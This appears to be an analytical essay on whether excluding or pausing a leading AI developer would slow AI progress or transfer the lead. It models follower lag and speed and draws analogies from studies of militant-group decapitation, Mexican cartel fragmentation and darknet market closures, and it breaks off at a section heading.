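# Would removing the leading AI developers slow AI progress or transfer the lead?

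## What removal means and how its effect can be measured

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI models, and any of them could drop out. A court might order one to stop, a government might bar it from the market or cut off its supplies, or its own managers might decide to stop. AI progress could then slow down, or it could continue much as before with a rival in the lead. The outcome depends on how far behind the rivals were, how much they had relied on the company that left, and where its people and machines go next.

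The frontier is the highest level of AI capability any developer has reached at a given time. A leading developer is a company whose best models are at or very near the frontier, and a follower is a developer whose best models trail it. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. Removal here means only that a developer is lawfully excluded from frontier work or decides to stop or pause it. The lead has transferred when another developer takes the leader's place and the frontier keeps advancing at about the same speed as before.

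The question became practical in 2026, when leading developers began to ask for a slower pace while insisting that none of them could slow down alone. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition based on this premise, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave the clearest account of the reasoning in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that any one laboratory could pause immediately, but that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), unilaterally committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to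 giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among states and among companies, and thought that parts of the coordination among companies would need government support.

These statements are convenient for the companies, since they excuse each one from going first. Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember and a critic of the industry, said that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. But the claim that one company stopping alone would achieve little could still be true, even if it suits the companies. In November, four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop five developers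 at once from developing or deploying new models, which would not depend on any company going first, as Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

### Three outcomes

Saying that a removal worked can mean that the targeted organization declined, that the whole field slowed down, or that the new leading developer is more careful than the last one. None of these implies the others. Suppose a court bars company A from training new models, and its customers leave and its engineers resign. The order has damaged company A, but if company B hires the engineers, rents the idle data centers and ships an equally strong model five months later, the field has hardly slowed. If B also skips the tests that A used to run, the public is worse off than before the order. The field can also slow without damage to any leading developer, as it would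 if all of them joined a pause.

How careful the successor would be is the hardest of these to judge. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, discusses an objection she credits to the writer Scott Alexander, that criticism of AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones get there first. Anthropic made a similar point in its June essay, warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Its chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that a careful developer lowers the total risk from AI compared with a world without it, because rivals adopt the safety methods it publishes and imitate the practices that attract recruits to it. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided them, and he reports that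 those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is his own testimony, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion, though the mechanism is plausible.

Grace answered the objection with a toy model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of each one's safety work also protects the other. In one version, misaligned AI carries a 7 percent chance of catastrophe and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety. If the careful developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero. That is still its best choice, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace made up the numbers and thought the models were probably not very good, but they do show that the best choice depends on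 how much of one developer's safety work also protects the other.

How a developer is removed therefore matters. A company that pauses its training runs but keeps its safety researchers at work is roughly in the position of Grace's careful developer, because it gives up the lead and still protects people from the winner's mistakes. A company that closes because of a court order or a loss of funding cannot do this, because its safety research stops too. Outsiders can at least partly check how careful a successor is, for instance by looking at whether it admits independent evaluators and whether it has ever held back a model.

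### What survives the loss of a leader

Security scholars have studied a harsher form of loss called leadership decapitation, which means removing an organization's leader to weaken it. Their cases include leaders who were killed or captured, and the findings are relevant to AI only for what they show about how organizations cope with losing a leader.

The effect of removing a leader depends partly on succession, the process by which an organization replaces a lost leader. If a chief executive resigns on Friday and the board has the finance director running the company by Monday, succession has worked. Succession is easier where institutionalization is high, meaning that the organization runs on rules, roles and records rather than on particular people. At Anthropic, for example, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in. The company estimates that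 such a check on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This routine does not depend on any one engineer, so it would continue even if the best of them quit.

Other know-how has already diffused, meaning that it has spread from the organization that had it to others. Google researchers published the Transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017, and Anthropic notes that all current frontier models use it. Excluding Google from AI now would not stop other developers from using the Transformer.

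Tacit knowledge spreads less easily than published research. It is skill that people learn by doing and pass on in person, because nobody has fully written it down. One example is what AI researchers call "research taste", a sense of what is worth working on, how far to trust a result and when to give up on an idea. A trailing developer can read every paper the leader publishes and still lack this skill, but it can gain it faster by hiring someone who has it.

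In AI, some of this skill may be moving from people into the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the human's or the model's next step was better. The company's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The test favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments where the human could have done better. On 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If the trend continues, though, more of a company's skill will be stored in files that a court can freeze or a buyer can acquire, and less of it will leave with the staff.

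### The lag and the speed of the follower

A little arithmetic turns these ideas into months. Measure capability in months of the leader's progress, and start the clock on the day of the removal. Had the leader stayed, its capability at month *t* would have been *t*. The follower's capability is

−*L* + *s*·*t*

where *L* is its lag on the day of the removal and *s* is its speed relative to the leader's. With *s* = 1 the follower advances exactly as fast as the leader would have done. It reaches the old frontier, the level at which the leader stopped, after *L*/*s* months, and until then the frontier stands still. After that the frontier trails its old path by *L* + (1 − *s*)·*t*.

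This example assumes a lag of six months, which is realistic. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The speeds are only illustrative.

If *s* = 1, removing the leader causes a one-time delay of six months at the frontier, because the follower continues its own research program. Six months is not trivial at the current pace. Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months.

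Now suppose that the follower had been copying the leader by reading its papers and by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. With nobody left to copy, the follower's speed falls to *s* = 0.75. It needs eight months to reach the old frontier, and every later year of progress takes 16 months. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he does not say by how much. Removing the leader would take that acceleration away. Less of it would be lost if the leader's last system were an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because followers could go on learning from it after the company had stopped.

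The follower may instead inherit the leader's staff and its compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. If this raises its speed to *s* = 1.2, it passes the old frontier after five months, and the frontier is back on its old path after 30 months. From then on the frontier is ahead of that path, so the removal has made AI progress faster. Anthropic's account of research lends this case some support. The company wrote that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that progress in between depends mostly on tools and resources, which a competitor can buy.

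| Follower's speed (*s*), with a lag of six months | Months to reach the old frontier | Months per later "year" of progress | Distance from the old path after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 9 behind | 12 behind | 15 behind |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 behind | 6 behind | 6 behind |
| 1.2 | 5 | 10 | 3.6 behind | 1.2 behind | 1.2 ahead |

The lag sets the delay in the first months, but over several years the follower's speed, *s*, matters far more. Small errors in *s* greatly change the estimated recovery time. At *s* = 1.1 the frontier needs 60 months to regain its old path, twice as long as at 1.2. Lags can be estimated by comparing models on the same tests, but no test can measure how fast a follower would move without the leader, and much of the disagreement about removal comes from different guesses about that speed.

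When there are several followers, the most advanced one sets the frontier, and which follower leads can change over time. If one developer starts three months behind with a speed of 0.9 and another starts nine months behind with a speed of 1.1, the first stays ahead for thirty months before the second overtakes it. If a measure stops several developers at once, the relevant lag is that of the nearest developer it doesn't stop. On Amodei's figures, stopping one American company might delay the frontier by a few months, and stopping all of them might delay it by six to twelve months, provided that the remaining developers kept up the old speed.

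The same scheme applies to a temporary stop. Let the follower's speed be 1. A leader that resumes within the lag is still ahead and has delayed the frontier by the length of its pause. If it waits longer, the follower passes it, and the extra time doesn't delay the frontier further. A pause by the leader alone can therefore delay the frontier by at most the lag. The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November for its next training run is a sizable part of a lead of "a few months".

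All of this assumes that followers want to continue. Axios described the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Grace had questioned that description in 2022. In her basic game, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so both build. She then added a 50 percent chance that both players lose the ten units they each own if either builds. The best move is then to do whatever the other player does. If developers saw the danger that way, one company's withdrawal could persuade the rest to stop, and *s* would fall toward zero. A follower who thinks disaster is very unlikely keeps building, as in the basic game.

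Progress can also stall because nobody is seriously trying. Grace recounts that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but no one made a determined effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. A similar eleven-year gap looks unlikely for AI in 2026, because many developers behind the leaders have the money and motive to continue the work.

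The same four questions therefore apply to any organization, field or market that has lost its leader. Was the loss a person, a supply of chips, a legal permission or an entire company? What staff, records, published methods and equipment remained? Who took over, how far behind the leader had they been, and how careful were they? How did the field develop afterward, compared with where it was already heading?

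## Militant groups after the loss of a leader

Militant groups lose their leaders often enough for political scientists to study the effects statistically. Two of the main researchers, Jenna Jordan and Bryan Price, studied overlapping periods but disagree. Jordan finds that losing a leader does not make a group more likely to collapse and that some groups become more active afterward, while Price finds that it makes a group several times more likely to end. The reasons for the disagreement are more useful for the AI question than either result, because the answer depends heavily on what researchers count as an effect and how long they wait for it.

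### Why the counts disagree

Jordan's first large study, from 2009, covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost its leader, or someone just below the leader, to death or arrest. She counted an incident as a success for the state if the group then stayed inactive for two years. Only 17 percent of the incidents met that standard, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. She also compared whole groups. As she summarized in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, 53 percent of the groups that had lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 percent of those that had never lost one. On these figures, losing a leader seems to help a group survive.

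Part of that gap could arise because groups that last longer have more time to lose a leader. Suppose that losing a leader had no effect on how long a group lasted, and that every group had a 5 percent chance of losing one each year. A group that lasted two years would have about a 10 percent chance of losing a leader, and a group that lasted twenty years would have a 64 percent chance. Long-lived groups would therefore be overrepresented among those that lost a leader, and the loss would appear to have made them last longer.

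Survival analysis avoids this problem. Medical researchers use it to compare treatments, and *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) used it to study how losing a leader affects militant groups. The analyst follows each group year by year and calculates the hazard rate, which is the share of groups active at the start of a year that ended during it. A group counts as having its leader until the year it loses him and as having lost him from then on, so its years before the loss aren't counted as years after it. Groups still active when the study ends stay in the data as having lasted at least that long.

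Price's version, the Cox model, has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the hazard of a comparison group at time *t*, *x* is a feature of the group (for instance 1 if it has lost its leader and 0 if it hasn't), and β is the weight of that feature. The factor e^β is the hazard ratio, and a ratio of 2 means that the feature doubles the yearly risk of ending. To see what such ratios imply, suppose that 6 percent of groups end in an ordinary year. A ratio of 3.6 raises that to about 22 percent. After five years at those rates, 73 percent of the undisturbed groups would still exist, and only 30 percent of the others.

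Price applied the model to 207 groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. His hazard ratio was between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on whether he assumed the effect of a loss lasted one year, two years or indefinitely. The ratio fell with the age of the group. His fitted curve, e^(2.17 − 0.073t), gives 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price concludes that by about twenty years the loss may make no difference, presumably because the estimate for such old groups is too imprecise to rule that out.

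Timing can't explain the whole disagreement, because Price's raw counts also point the other way. By 2008, 71 percent of the groups in his data that lost a leader had ended (93 of 131), compared with 58 percent of those that did not (44 of 76). The choice of groups probably matters here. Price generally included only groups with at least four attacks, one of them fatal, because he thought the standard databases were far too inclusive. One of their entries was a German group whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at a ministry. Groups like that tend to disappear before anyone removes their leader, so including many of them adds many groups that ended with their leader in place.

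Results also differ depending on whether incidents or groups are counted. Suppose a group survives the loss of four leaders, one after another, then collapses after losing a fifth. Under Jordan's 2009 method, this counts as four failures and one success, whereas a count of groups would include it once, as a group that lost its leaders and ended.

Price and Jordan also disagree about how long to follow a group after it loses its leader. In Price's data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, so most would fail Jordan's test, which he considers too strict. In *Article Review 15*, a review of his article, Jordan (2012) replies that if a group declines ten years after the loss, something else may well have caused the decline. This is a reasonable objection to long-run effects, but Price still found a higher risk of groups ending when he limited the effect to a single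 year. Also, 40 of 131 is 30 percent, which isn't obviously low. His groups lasted about 16 years on average, so at a constant risk, very roughly 12 percent of them would end in any two-year period.

Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, uses a far larger dataset of 1,276 losses between 1970 and 2016. Tankel, in a collection of reviews of the book called *No Silver Bullets*, counts 180 groups in the data. Jordan again found no statistically significant effect on how long groups survive, and found that activity rose among the most active groups. But Price counted only top leaders, while Jordan also included people in the layer below. According to the book's chapter summaries, groups were more likely to cease activity after losing the top leader than after losing someone from that lower layer. Some of the difference between Jordan's and Price's findings may therefore come from her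 combining the two kinds of loss.

The total is large, but most of the losses fell on just nine groups, according to Megan Stewart, one of the reviewers in Tankel's collection. Another reviewer, Craig Whiteside, questions the attack figures. Jordan's source lists 5 attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006. Whiteside's archive holds 1,104 media statements that the group and its successor issued that year, and more than 90 percent of them claim one or more attacks. Whiteside agrees with Jordan's general conclusion, but errors of that size make her attack figures unreliable in this case.

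A group can also survive but become less effective, and a researcher who records only whether it survives would miss the decline. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) uses letters between al-Qaeda's leaders to examine whether the organization could replace the people it lost with equally skilled ones, and whether its efficiency and internal control suffered. The letters suggest appreciable damage on many of these measures.

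### Leaders are not lost at random

Even with a perfect count, selection would remain a problem, because comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that did not mixes the effect of the loss with the reasons for it. A government may target a group's leaders most aggressively when it is already winning, in which case the loss of a leader would have little to do with the group's later collapse. It may also target them in desperation when the group is growing, which would make the loss look useless or harmful.

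*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) compares successful attempts to remove a militant leader with failed ones. Governments were targeting the leader in both cases, and Johnston argues that whether they succeeded was largely a matter of luck. If so, the failed attempts show what would have happened to the groups that lost their leaders had they kept them. He collected 118 attempts, 46 of them successful, from 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003.

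In years when an attempt to remove a leader succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when an attempt failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9 percent of campaigns ended in an average year and about 5 percent ended in a government victory. But Johnston stresses that losing a leader is usually not decisive by itself.

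The design depends on luck having decided which attempts succeeded, and Johnston checked this as far as he could. Before the attempts, the successes and failures were similar in government income, degree of democracy, military size, terrain and distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. He also considered whether failed attempts might have created the gap by angering people and prolonging the war. Compared with similar years without an attempt, failed attempts changed the chances of victory and of an end to the war by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, while successful ones raised both by nearly 30 points.

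Jordan objects that a group that survived a failed attempt may have lost other leaders earlier, so it isn't a clean example of a group left alone. She would compare groups that faced successful or failed attempts with groups that never lost a leader. That would bring back the selection problem Johnston was trying to avoid, so his comparison seems the better test of cause and effect, at least for the year of the loss, though it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

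*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) used the same design in Pakistan, comparing groups that lost a leader with groups whose leader survived an attempt, and found that attacks increased after a loss. The increase was statistically clear in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 percent. Johnston, averaging over many countries, had found fewer attacks once he controlled for region and other differences. One possible explanation is that leaders sometimes restrain their subordinates as well as direct them, so a group without its leader may be less able to win a war but more likely to attack.

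To address selection bias, Price studied leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since such deaths should have little to do with a group's strength. None of their groups ended in the year of the death, but over the rest of their existence they were 2.5 times likelier to end than groups that had no such death. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 11 leaders by one of his counts and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, it suggests that losing a leader contributes to a group's end, sometimes years later.

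Groups may also adapt to being targeted. Stewart suggests that organizations that expect to lose leaders prepare for it, for instance with clear succession plans. The Islamist and separatist groups that look durable in Jordan's data were also frequent targets, so they may have learned to cope. If so, their durability is partly a result of repeated losses and not a fixed trait of their ideologies.

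### What makes a leader hard to replace

In Price's theory, the loss of a leader damages an organization only if the leader mattered to its performance and a successor is hard to find. He argues that terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, clandestine and built around values.

Violence makes a leader harder to replace because someone who asks people to risk their lives without legal authority over them has to rely on charisma, which an organization can't pass on to a successor. Secrecy discourages record-keeping, since written records can help the police. Leaders who fear a coup have another reason to keep their deputies uninformed. In a group built around values, the leader often defines the goals and explains why they deserve sacrifice. Such a group can't replace him with money alone, as a business might, because followers have to believe in his successor.

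Some of Price's examples fit well. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, who led Germany's Red Army Faction, his would-be successors may have been better managers, but they lacked his ideological standing, and rivalries split the group. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo lost over 90 percent of its members during the 1990s, the decade of its leader's arrest. Johnston adds the JVP, a communist insurgency in Sri Lanka. After the authorities captured its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, his commanders could not carry out the operations he had planned. The government quickly defeated the group, and the same thing happened in its second uprising years later.

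Losing a leader does more harm to a young group, which has few routines and depends on what its leader knows. An older group has had time to develop routines that outlast individuals, which would explain why Price's hazard ratio falls as groups age.

Jordan objects that if every terrorist group is violent, secret and built around values, the theory predicts that all of them are fragile, and many are not. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept bureaucratic records despite the danger, and some groups pay their members. In her own theory, which she calls organizational resilience, she tries to explain the variation with bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Bureaucracy provides a chain of command, so members know who takes over and which rules still apply. Popular support provides money, recruits and shelter while the group reorganizes. Ideology helps when the surrounding community already shares the group's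 beliefs, as is often true of religious and separatist beliefs, because the group then doesn't need a leader to explain them.

Larger and older groups should be more bureaucratic, and in her 2009 data they were also more likely to survive. Groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader, and groups over forty never did. Among groups of 500 to 1,000 members, those that had lost a leader collapsed at a rate 46 percent lower than those that had not.

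Price and Jordan agree that age protects a group, and both see the effect of losing a leader fading once a group is around twenty years old. They disagree about size and religion. Price found no difference between large and small groups. In his data, religious groups were 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist ones in ordinary circumstances, but almost five times more likely to end after losing a leader, which he attributes to the leader's role as interpreter of the faith. In Jordan's 2009 data, religious groups that had lost a leader fell apart 15 percent less often than religious groups that had not. The safest part of either theory to apply to other organizations is the point on which they agree, that established routines protect a group.

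Jordan's clearest example of resilience is Hamas, which repeatedly lost leaders between 1988 and 2014. It had a hierarchy at the top, loosely connected local networks below, and schools and social services that tied it to the Palestinian public. Two of its top leaders died in 2004, and two years later it won the Palestinian legislative elections. Public support for it grew over the whole period. The number of its attacks also rose, though they may have become less deadly.

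The Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, is harder to classify. Price and Johnston both treat the 1992 capture of its leader, Abimael Guzmán, as a heavy blow. According to one account Price quotes, Guzmán feared a coup so much that he prepared nobody to replace him. In *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan argues instead that the group still had an organized chain of command and considerable support in 1992, and that Guzmán's version of Marxism was well enough established to survive without him. In her account, the loss of a leader could not do serious harm until 1999, when the authorities arrested his successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, and the group had already lost many members and much of its structure.

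The dates don't settle whether Guzmán's arrest in 1992 caused the decline. Under a two-year rule the arrest failed, but if its effect can last indefinitely, the slow decline up to 1999 counts as evidence that it worked. Jordan would attribute the decline to falling support, but support might have fallen partly because Guzmán was gone. *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* (Freeman, 2014) suggests a more useful way to look at such cases. Losing a leader matters if the leader still provides inspiration or operational direction. This can change as the organization matures, and a leader's title reveals little about whether they still play that role.

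Some organizations deliberately reduce their dependence on one person. Whiteside describes how the Iraqi group that became Islamic State did this after its founder died in 2006. It chose a little-known administrator with suitable formal credentials and began to attach legitimacy to the office. When a later leader died in 2019, the group did not reveal his successor's real name, yet none of its provinces abroad withdrew its allegiance. A founder who wants to be indispensable would not find this kind of institutionalization attractive, but the risk of suddenly losing a leader seems to have forced the group to adopt it.

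### How far the analogy reaches

A leading AI developer has few of the features that make succession hard in Price's theory. It operates legally, so it can document how it works without helping anyone destroy it. Its board can appoint a new chief executive, its deputies already run large parts of the business, and it can pay a successor very well. Price also distinguishes companies from militant groups, citing research in which the measured influence of business leaders is often weaker than expected, partly because markets, regulation and firm structure limit what they can change.

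Jordan's theory leads to the same prediction if investors and customers take the place of popular support. An AI company should usually survive the loss of its chief executive, and applying Price's hazard ratios to it would be a mistake.

Two facts about the leading developers weaken that prediction but don't overturn it. First, they aren't purely commercial. Amodei says that recruits choose between companies partly by their safety practices, and a founder who embodies such a cause may be harder to replace than a good manager. Second, some of them are young. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and Price's effect is still large for militant groups of those ages. But age is only a proxy for established routines, which a legal company with money can build much faster than a group in hiding. It is more helpful to ask, following Freeman's distinction, what the leader still provides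 that nobody else in the company can. What happened at OpenAI after its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 is a direct test of succession in an AI company.

Price's data include some losses that resemble corporate ones. A group was 5.8 times more likely to end in the year it expelled its leader than a group without turnover, and 4.7 times more likely in the year its leader resigned. The figure for death or capture was 7.2, but Price could not distinguish the three statistically. How a leader leaves may therefore matter little, but selection is a serious concern here too, because a leader may resign or be forced out precisely because the group is failing. Companies have the same problem, since boards seldom dismiss a chief executive when the company is doing well.

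A bigger difference is that the militant groups lose a person while the organization remains. If a court bars an AI developer from frontier work, or a government cuts off its chips, the chief executive may well stay, but the company loses its ability to compete. The closer comparison therefore treats the whole field as the organization and the excluded company as its leader. Such a field looks resilient under either theory, because it has published methods, trained people and plenty of money, and rivals already want the top position. But the next leading developer would emerge through competition rather than being appointed by a board.

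Johnston's method could conceivably be adapted to companies by comparing how quickly rivals advanced when a court excluded a developer with how quickly they advanced when a similar developer narrowly escaped exclusion. There are far too few such rulings for statistical analysis, but a lawsuit that almost succeeds could still be informative.

The studies of militant groups are the least useful for judging who benefits when a leader is lost. Price found that groups with rivals were 39 percent less likely to end, but he didn't measure whether the rivals grew when a group lost its leader. He also counted a group as ended after two years without a violent attack, regardless of where its members went. By a similar measure, an AI developer that shut down would count as ended even if a competitor had hired its whole research staff.

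A few researchers have studied how one group's loss of a leader affects other groups. Tominaga (2016), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone?*, measured the effects on similar organizations, and Jordan reads the results as uncertain, with some sign that the loss can deter others. The AI counterpart would be a developer that becomes more cautious after a court excludes its rival. Colin Clarke, the third reviewer in Tankel's collection, worries instead that a weakened group can break into splinters more violent than the original. Research on Mexican drug trafficking also suggests that when one organization loses its leader, competitors move into its territory, sometimes with more violence than before.

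## Drug cartels and darknet markets after the largest was broken up

Breaking up the largest firm in an illegal market leaves its customers and most of its suppliers in place, so any rival that can connect them can take over the lost firm's income. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that an activity moves elsewhere when the police suppress it in one place. Suppose one network sells 40 of every 100 packages of a drug in a city, and three others sell 20 each. If the police break up the largest network and each of the others sells about 13 more packages, together they replace nearly all of the lost sales.

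Unlike most researchers on militant groups, those who study the drug trade have also measured what happens in neighboring towns and on competing websites when an organization is weakened. For the AI question, this matters more than what happens to the organization itself.

### Violence after a cartel loses its leader

Between 2006 and 2012, Mexico's cartels lost more than 25 leaders and 160 regional lieutenants to arrest or death. Drug-related violence rose by almost 300 percent over the same period. This doesn't prove that removing leaders caused the violence, because the government may have targeted leaders where cartels were already at war, as one of the president's spokesmen argued.

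To separate the two explanations, Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, used a method called synthetic control. For each municipality where a cartel lost a leader or lieutenant, they took a weighted average of municipalities with no such loss, choosing weights that made it closely match the municipality's homicide record over the previous five and a half years. This average estimates what would have happened without the loss. If a town and its weighted average both had 10 killings a month before an arrest, and afterward the town had 14 and the average 11, the estimated effect is 3 killings a month, not 4.

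The researchers studied 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants lost by the end of 2010. They counted homicides of men aged 15 to 39 because death certificates don't record whether a killing was drug-related, and this group's deaths most closely followed the government's count of drug-related killings. In the six months after a leader's loss, these homicides were 36.5 percent higher than in the comparison, and homicides among everyone else were 34 percent higher. The estimates for the following six months were still positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Losing a lieutenant made no clear difference to homicides in the municipality where it happened.

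The violence also spread to neighboring municipalities, where homicides of people other than young men were about 30 percent higher in the second six months after a cartel lost a leader. Drug-related deaths rose most in neighbors with a port, airport, border crossing or similar transport link. Calderón and colleagues put that rise at 165 percent for the first six months, but the figure compares these places with other neighbors, where deaths seem to have fallen. Combining the two coefficients gives a rise of about 86 percent. The effect is statistically clear in the government's figures but not in the death certificates.

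The leader results rest on few cases, since the narrower version of the analysis had only 13 municipalities where a cartel lost a leader. The method also can't rule out other causes that coincided with the losses, such as the arrival of troops. Still, the two versions gave similar answers, and before the losses, homicides had not been rising faster in these municipalities than in the comparison group. But a local increase of about a third for half a year cannot explain a fourfold national increase. Calderón and colleagues cite other research finding that drug seizures in Colombia raised cocaine prices, which made Mexican smuggling routes more valuable and gave the cartels more reason to fight over them.

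They suggest several reasons why losing a leader might increase violence. Deputies may fight over the succession, and rival cartels may attack while the organization is weak. No court enforces agreements between traffickers, so they have trouble settling disputes peacefully. Local cells may also escape the supervision that had kept them working on long-distance smuggling, and turn to extortion and kidnapping in their own areas. This would explain why killings among the general population spread later than killings among young men.

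The effect also depends on which leader is removed. In Tijuana, one faction of the local cartel favored kidnapping, while another wanted to focus on smuggling. After the authorities arrested the head of the kidnapping faction in January 2010, the other faction regained control, and its leader was able to restrain his subordinates. Losing the more predatory leader apparently made the cartel less dangerous to residents.

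Another study of Mexico, *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, argues that losing a leader should weaken a criminal organization and briefly reduce violence before the group splits up. The security publication Lawfare summarizes the study's results as a short-lived fall in violence followed by a longer-term increase. Calderón and colleagues instead found an immediate rise, though both studies find more violence afterward.

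The clearest result in the other direction concerns the supply of drugs. American fentanyl seizures and overdose deaths began a marked decline around spring 2023, which the University of Virginia's *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* attributes to the disruption of cartels rather than to controls on chemical ingredients. Seizures are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard officials look. The paper emphasizes damage to production facilities, which are presumably harder to replace than a leader, and concludes that the gains erode as the market adapts.

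### How one cartel becomes several

A cartel that loses its leader may split into separate organizations. Crisis Group found that at least 107 of the Mexican criminal groups it identified began as splinters of others. The Zetas, once among the most important groups, now exist mainly as splinters. Esberg's newer study, *Criminal fragmentation in Mexico*, used reports from a citizen journalism site to identify more than 450 groups active between 2009 and 2020. It found that the removal of cartel leaders was correlated with the emergence of smaller groups. Esberg calls this evidence suggestive, and selection may explain part of the correlation.

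Some successors become stronger than the organization they came from. The Washington Examiner's *Killing cartel kingpins such as 'El Mencho' won't end the drug crisis* recounts how the Jalisco New Generation Cartel grew out of the remnants of the Milenio Cartel after Milenio lost its leaders. In other cases, the parts fight each other. New Lines Institute's *With a Kingpin's Death, Mexico Crosses a Cartel Red Line* describes how the arrest of a Sinaloa Cartel leader in 2024 started a conflict between two of the cartel's factions.

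Fragmentation doesn't always mean more violence nationwide. The number of Mexican criminal organizations involved in at least one death rose from 2 in 2005 to 23 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *El Mencho is dead*, but the national homicide rate has fallen since its peak in 2019, with a large drop in 2025 and early 2026. The Mexico Violence Resource Project notes that beyond some threshold, further splitting may not increase violence.

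Cartels may have split more readily because new ones could establish themselves more easily. Beatriz Magaloni, who worked on the 2015 study, said in East Idaho News' *Mexican Government's War on Drugs Tied to Increase in Homicides* that becoming an influential cartel used to be much harder. In the early 1990s, high-level national politicians loosely controlled all the cartels, so a newcomer presumably needed their tolerance as well as guns and a smuggling route.

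### Where darknet trade goes after a closure

Darknet markets are anonymous websites, used mostly to trade drugs, that work much like ordinary online marketplaces. Buyers usually pay in Bitcoin, the site or a separate service holds the money until the package arrives, and buyers rate the seller. Bitcoin transactions are public, so researchers can follow trade across many markets, which they can't do with street sales.

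*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020), the broadest study of closures, covers 31 markets between 2011 and 2019, of which 24 closed. Police raided nine of the 24, the operators of twelve ran off with their users' money (an "exit scam"), and three closed voluntarily. Total trade dropped after each closure but recovered within a mean of nine days and a median of three.

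Most active users moved to another market. Five days after a typical closure, recent users were returning to trade at 85 percent of the rate on the closing day. The median user who moved had traded about ten times as much as the median user who didn't, which explains how volume could recover even though some people left. About 66 percent of those who moved in the first week chose the same market, usually one of the largest. That market's share of all trade more than doubled within about six days, to 27 percent. Buyers and sellers want to be on the same market, so both had good reason to pick an obvious destination.

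Recovery took longer after Operation Onymous, in which American and European police closed several markets at once in November 2014. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, used customer reviews as a proxy for sales on five large markets, three of which the police had closed. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, Agora and Evolution. Sales then rose well above their earlier level, and Evolution ended up with about 72 percent of all reviews. Prices barely changed.

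The nine-week and nine-day figures measure slightly different things. ElBahrawy and colleagues identified when the trend in total Bitcoin trade turned upward again, averaging over many closures, some of them small. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni tracked reviews after an unusually broad raid, using incomplete weekly data. The breadth of that raid probably also contributed to the gap, because it left fewer markets to move to and gave sellers on the surviving ones reason to fear they would be next.

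Only 6 percent of sellers who had sold exclusively on the closed markets were recognizably selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks after the closures, and 8 percent after twelve weeks. Some may have changed their names or moved to smaller sites. Among sellers who already had accounts on both closed and surviving markets, 86 percent were still selling after four weeks. Trade therefore recovered mostly without displaced sellers returning under their old names. Sellers already established on the surviving markets, and newcomers who joined later, could serve the customers instead.

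### Why Operation Bayonet did more damage

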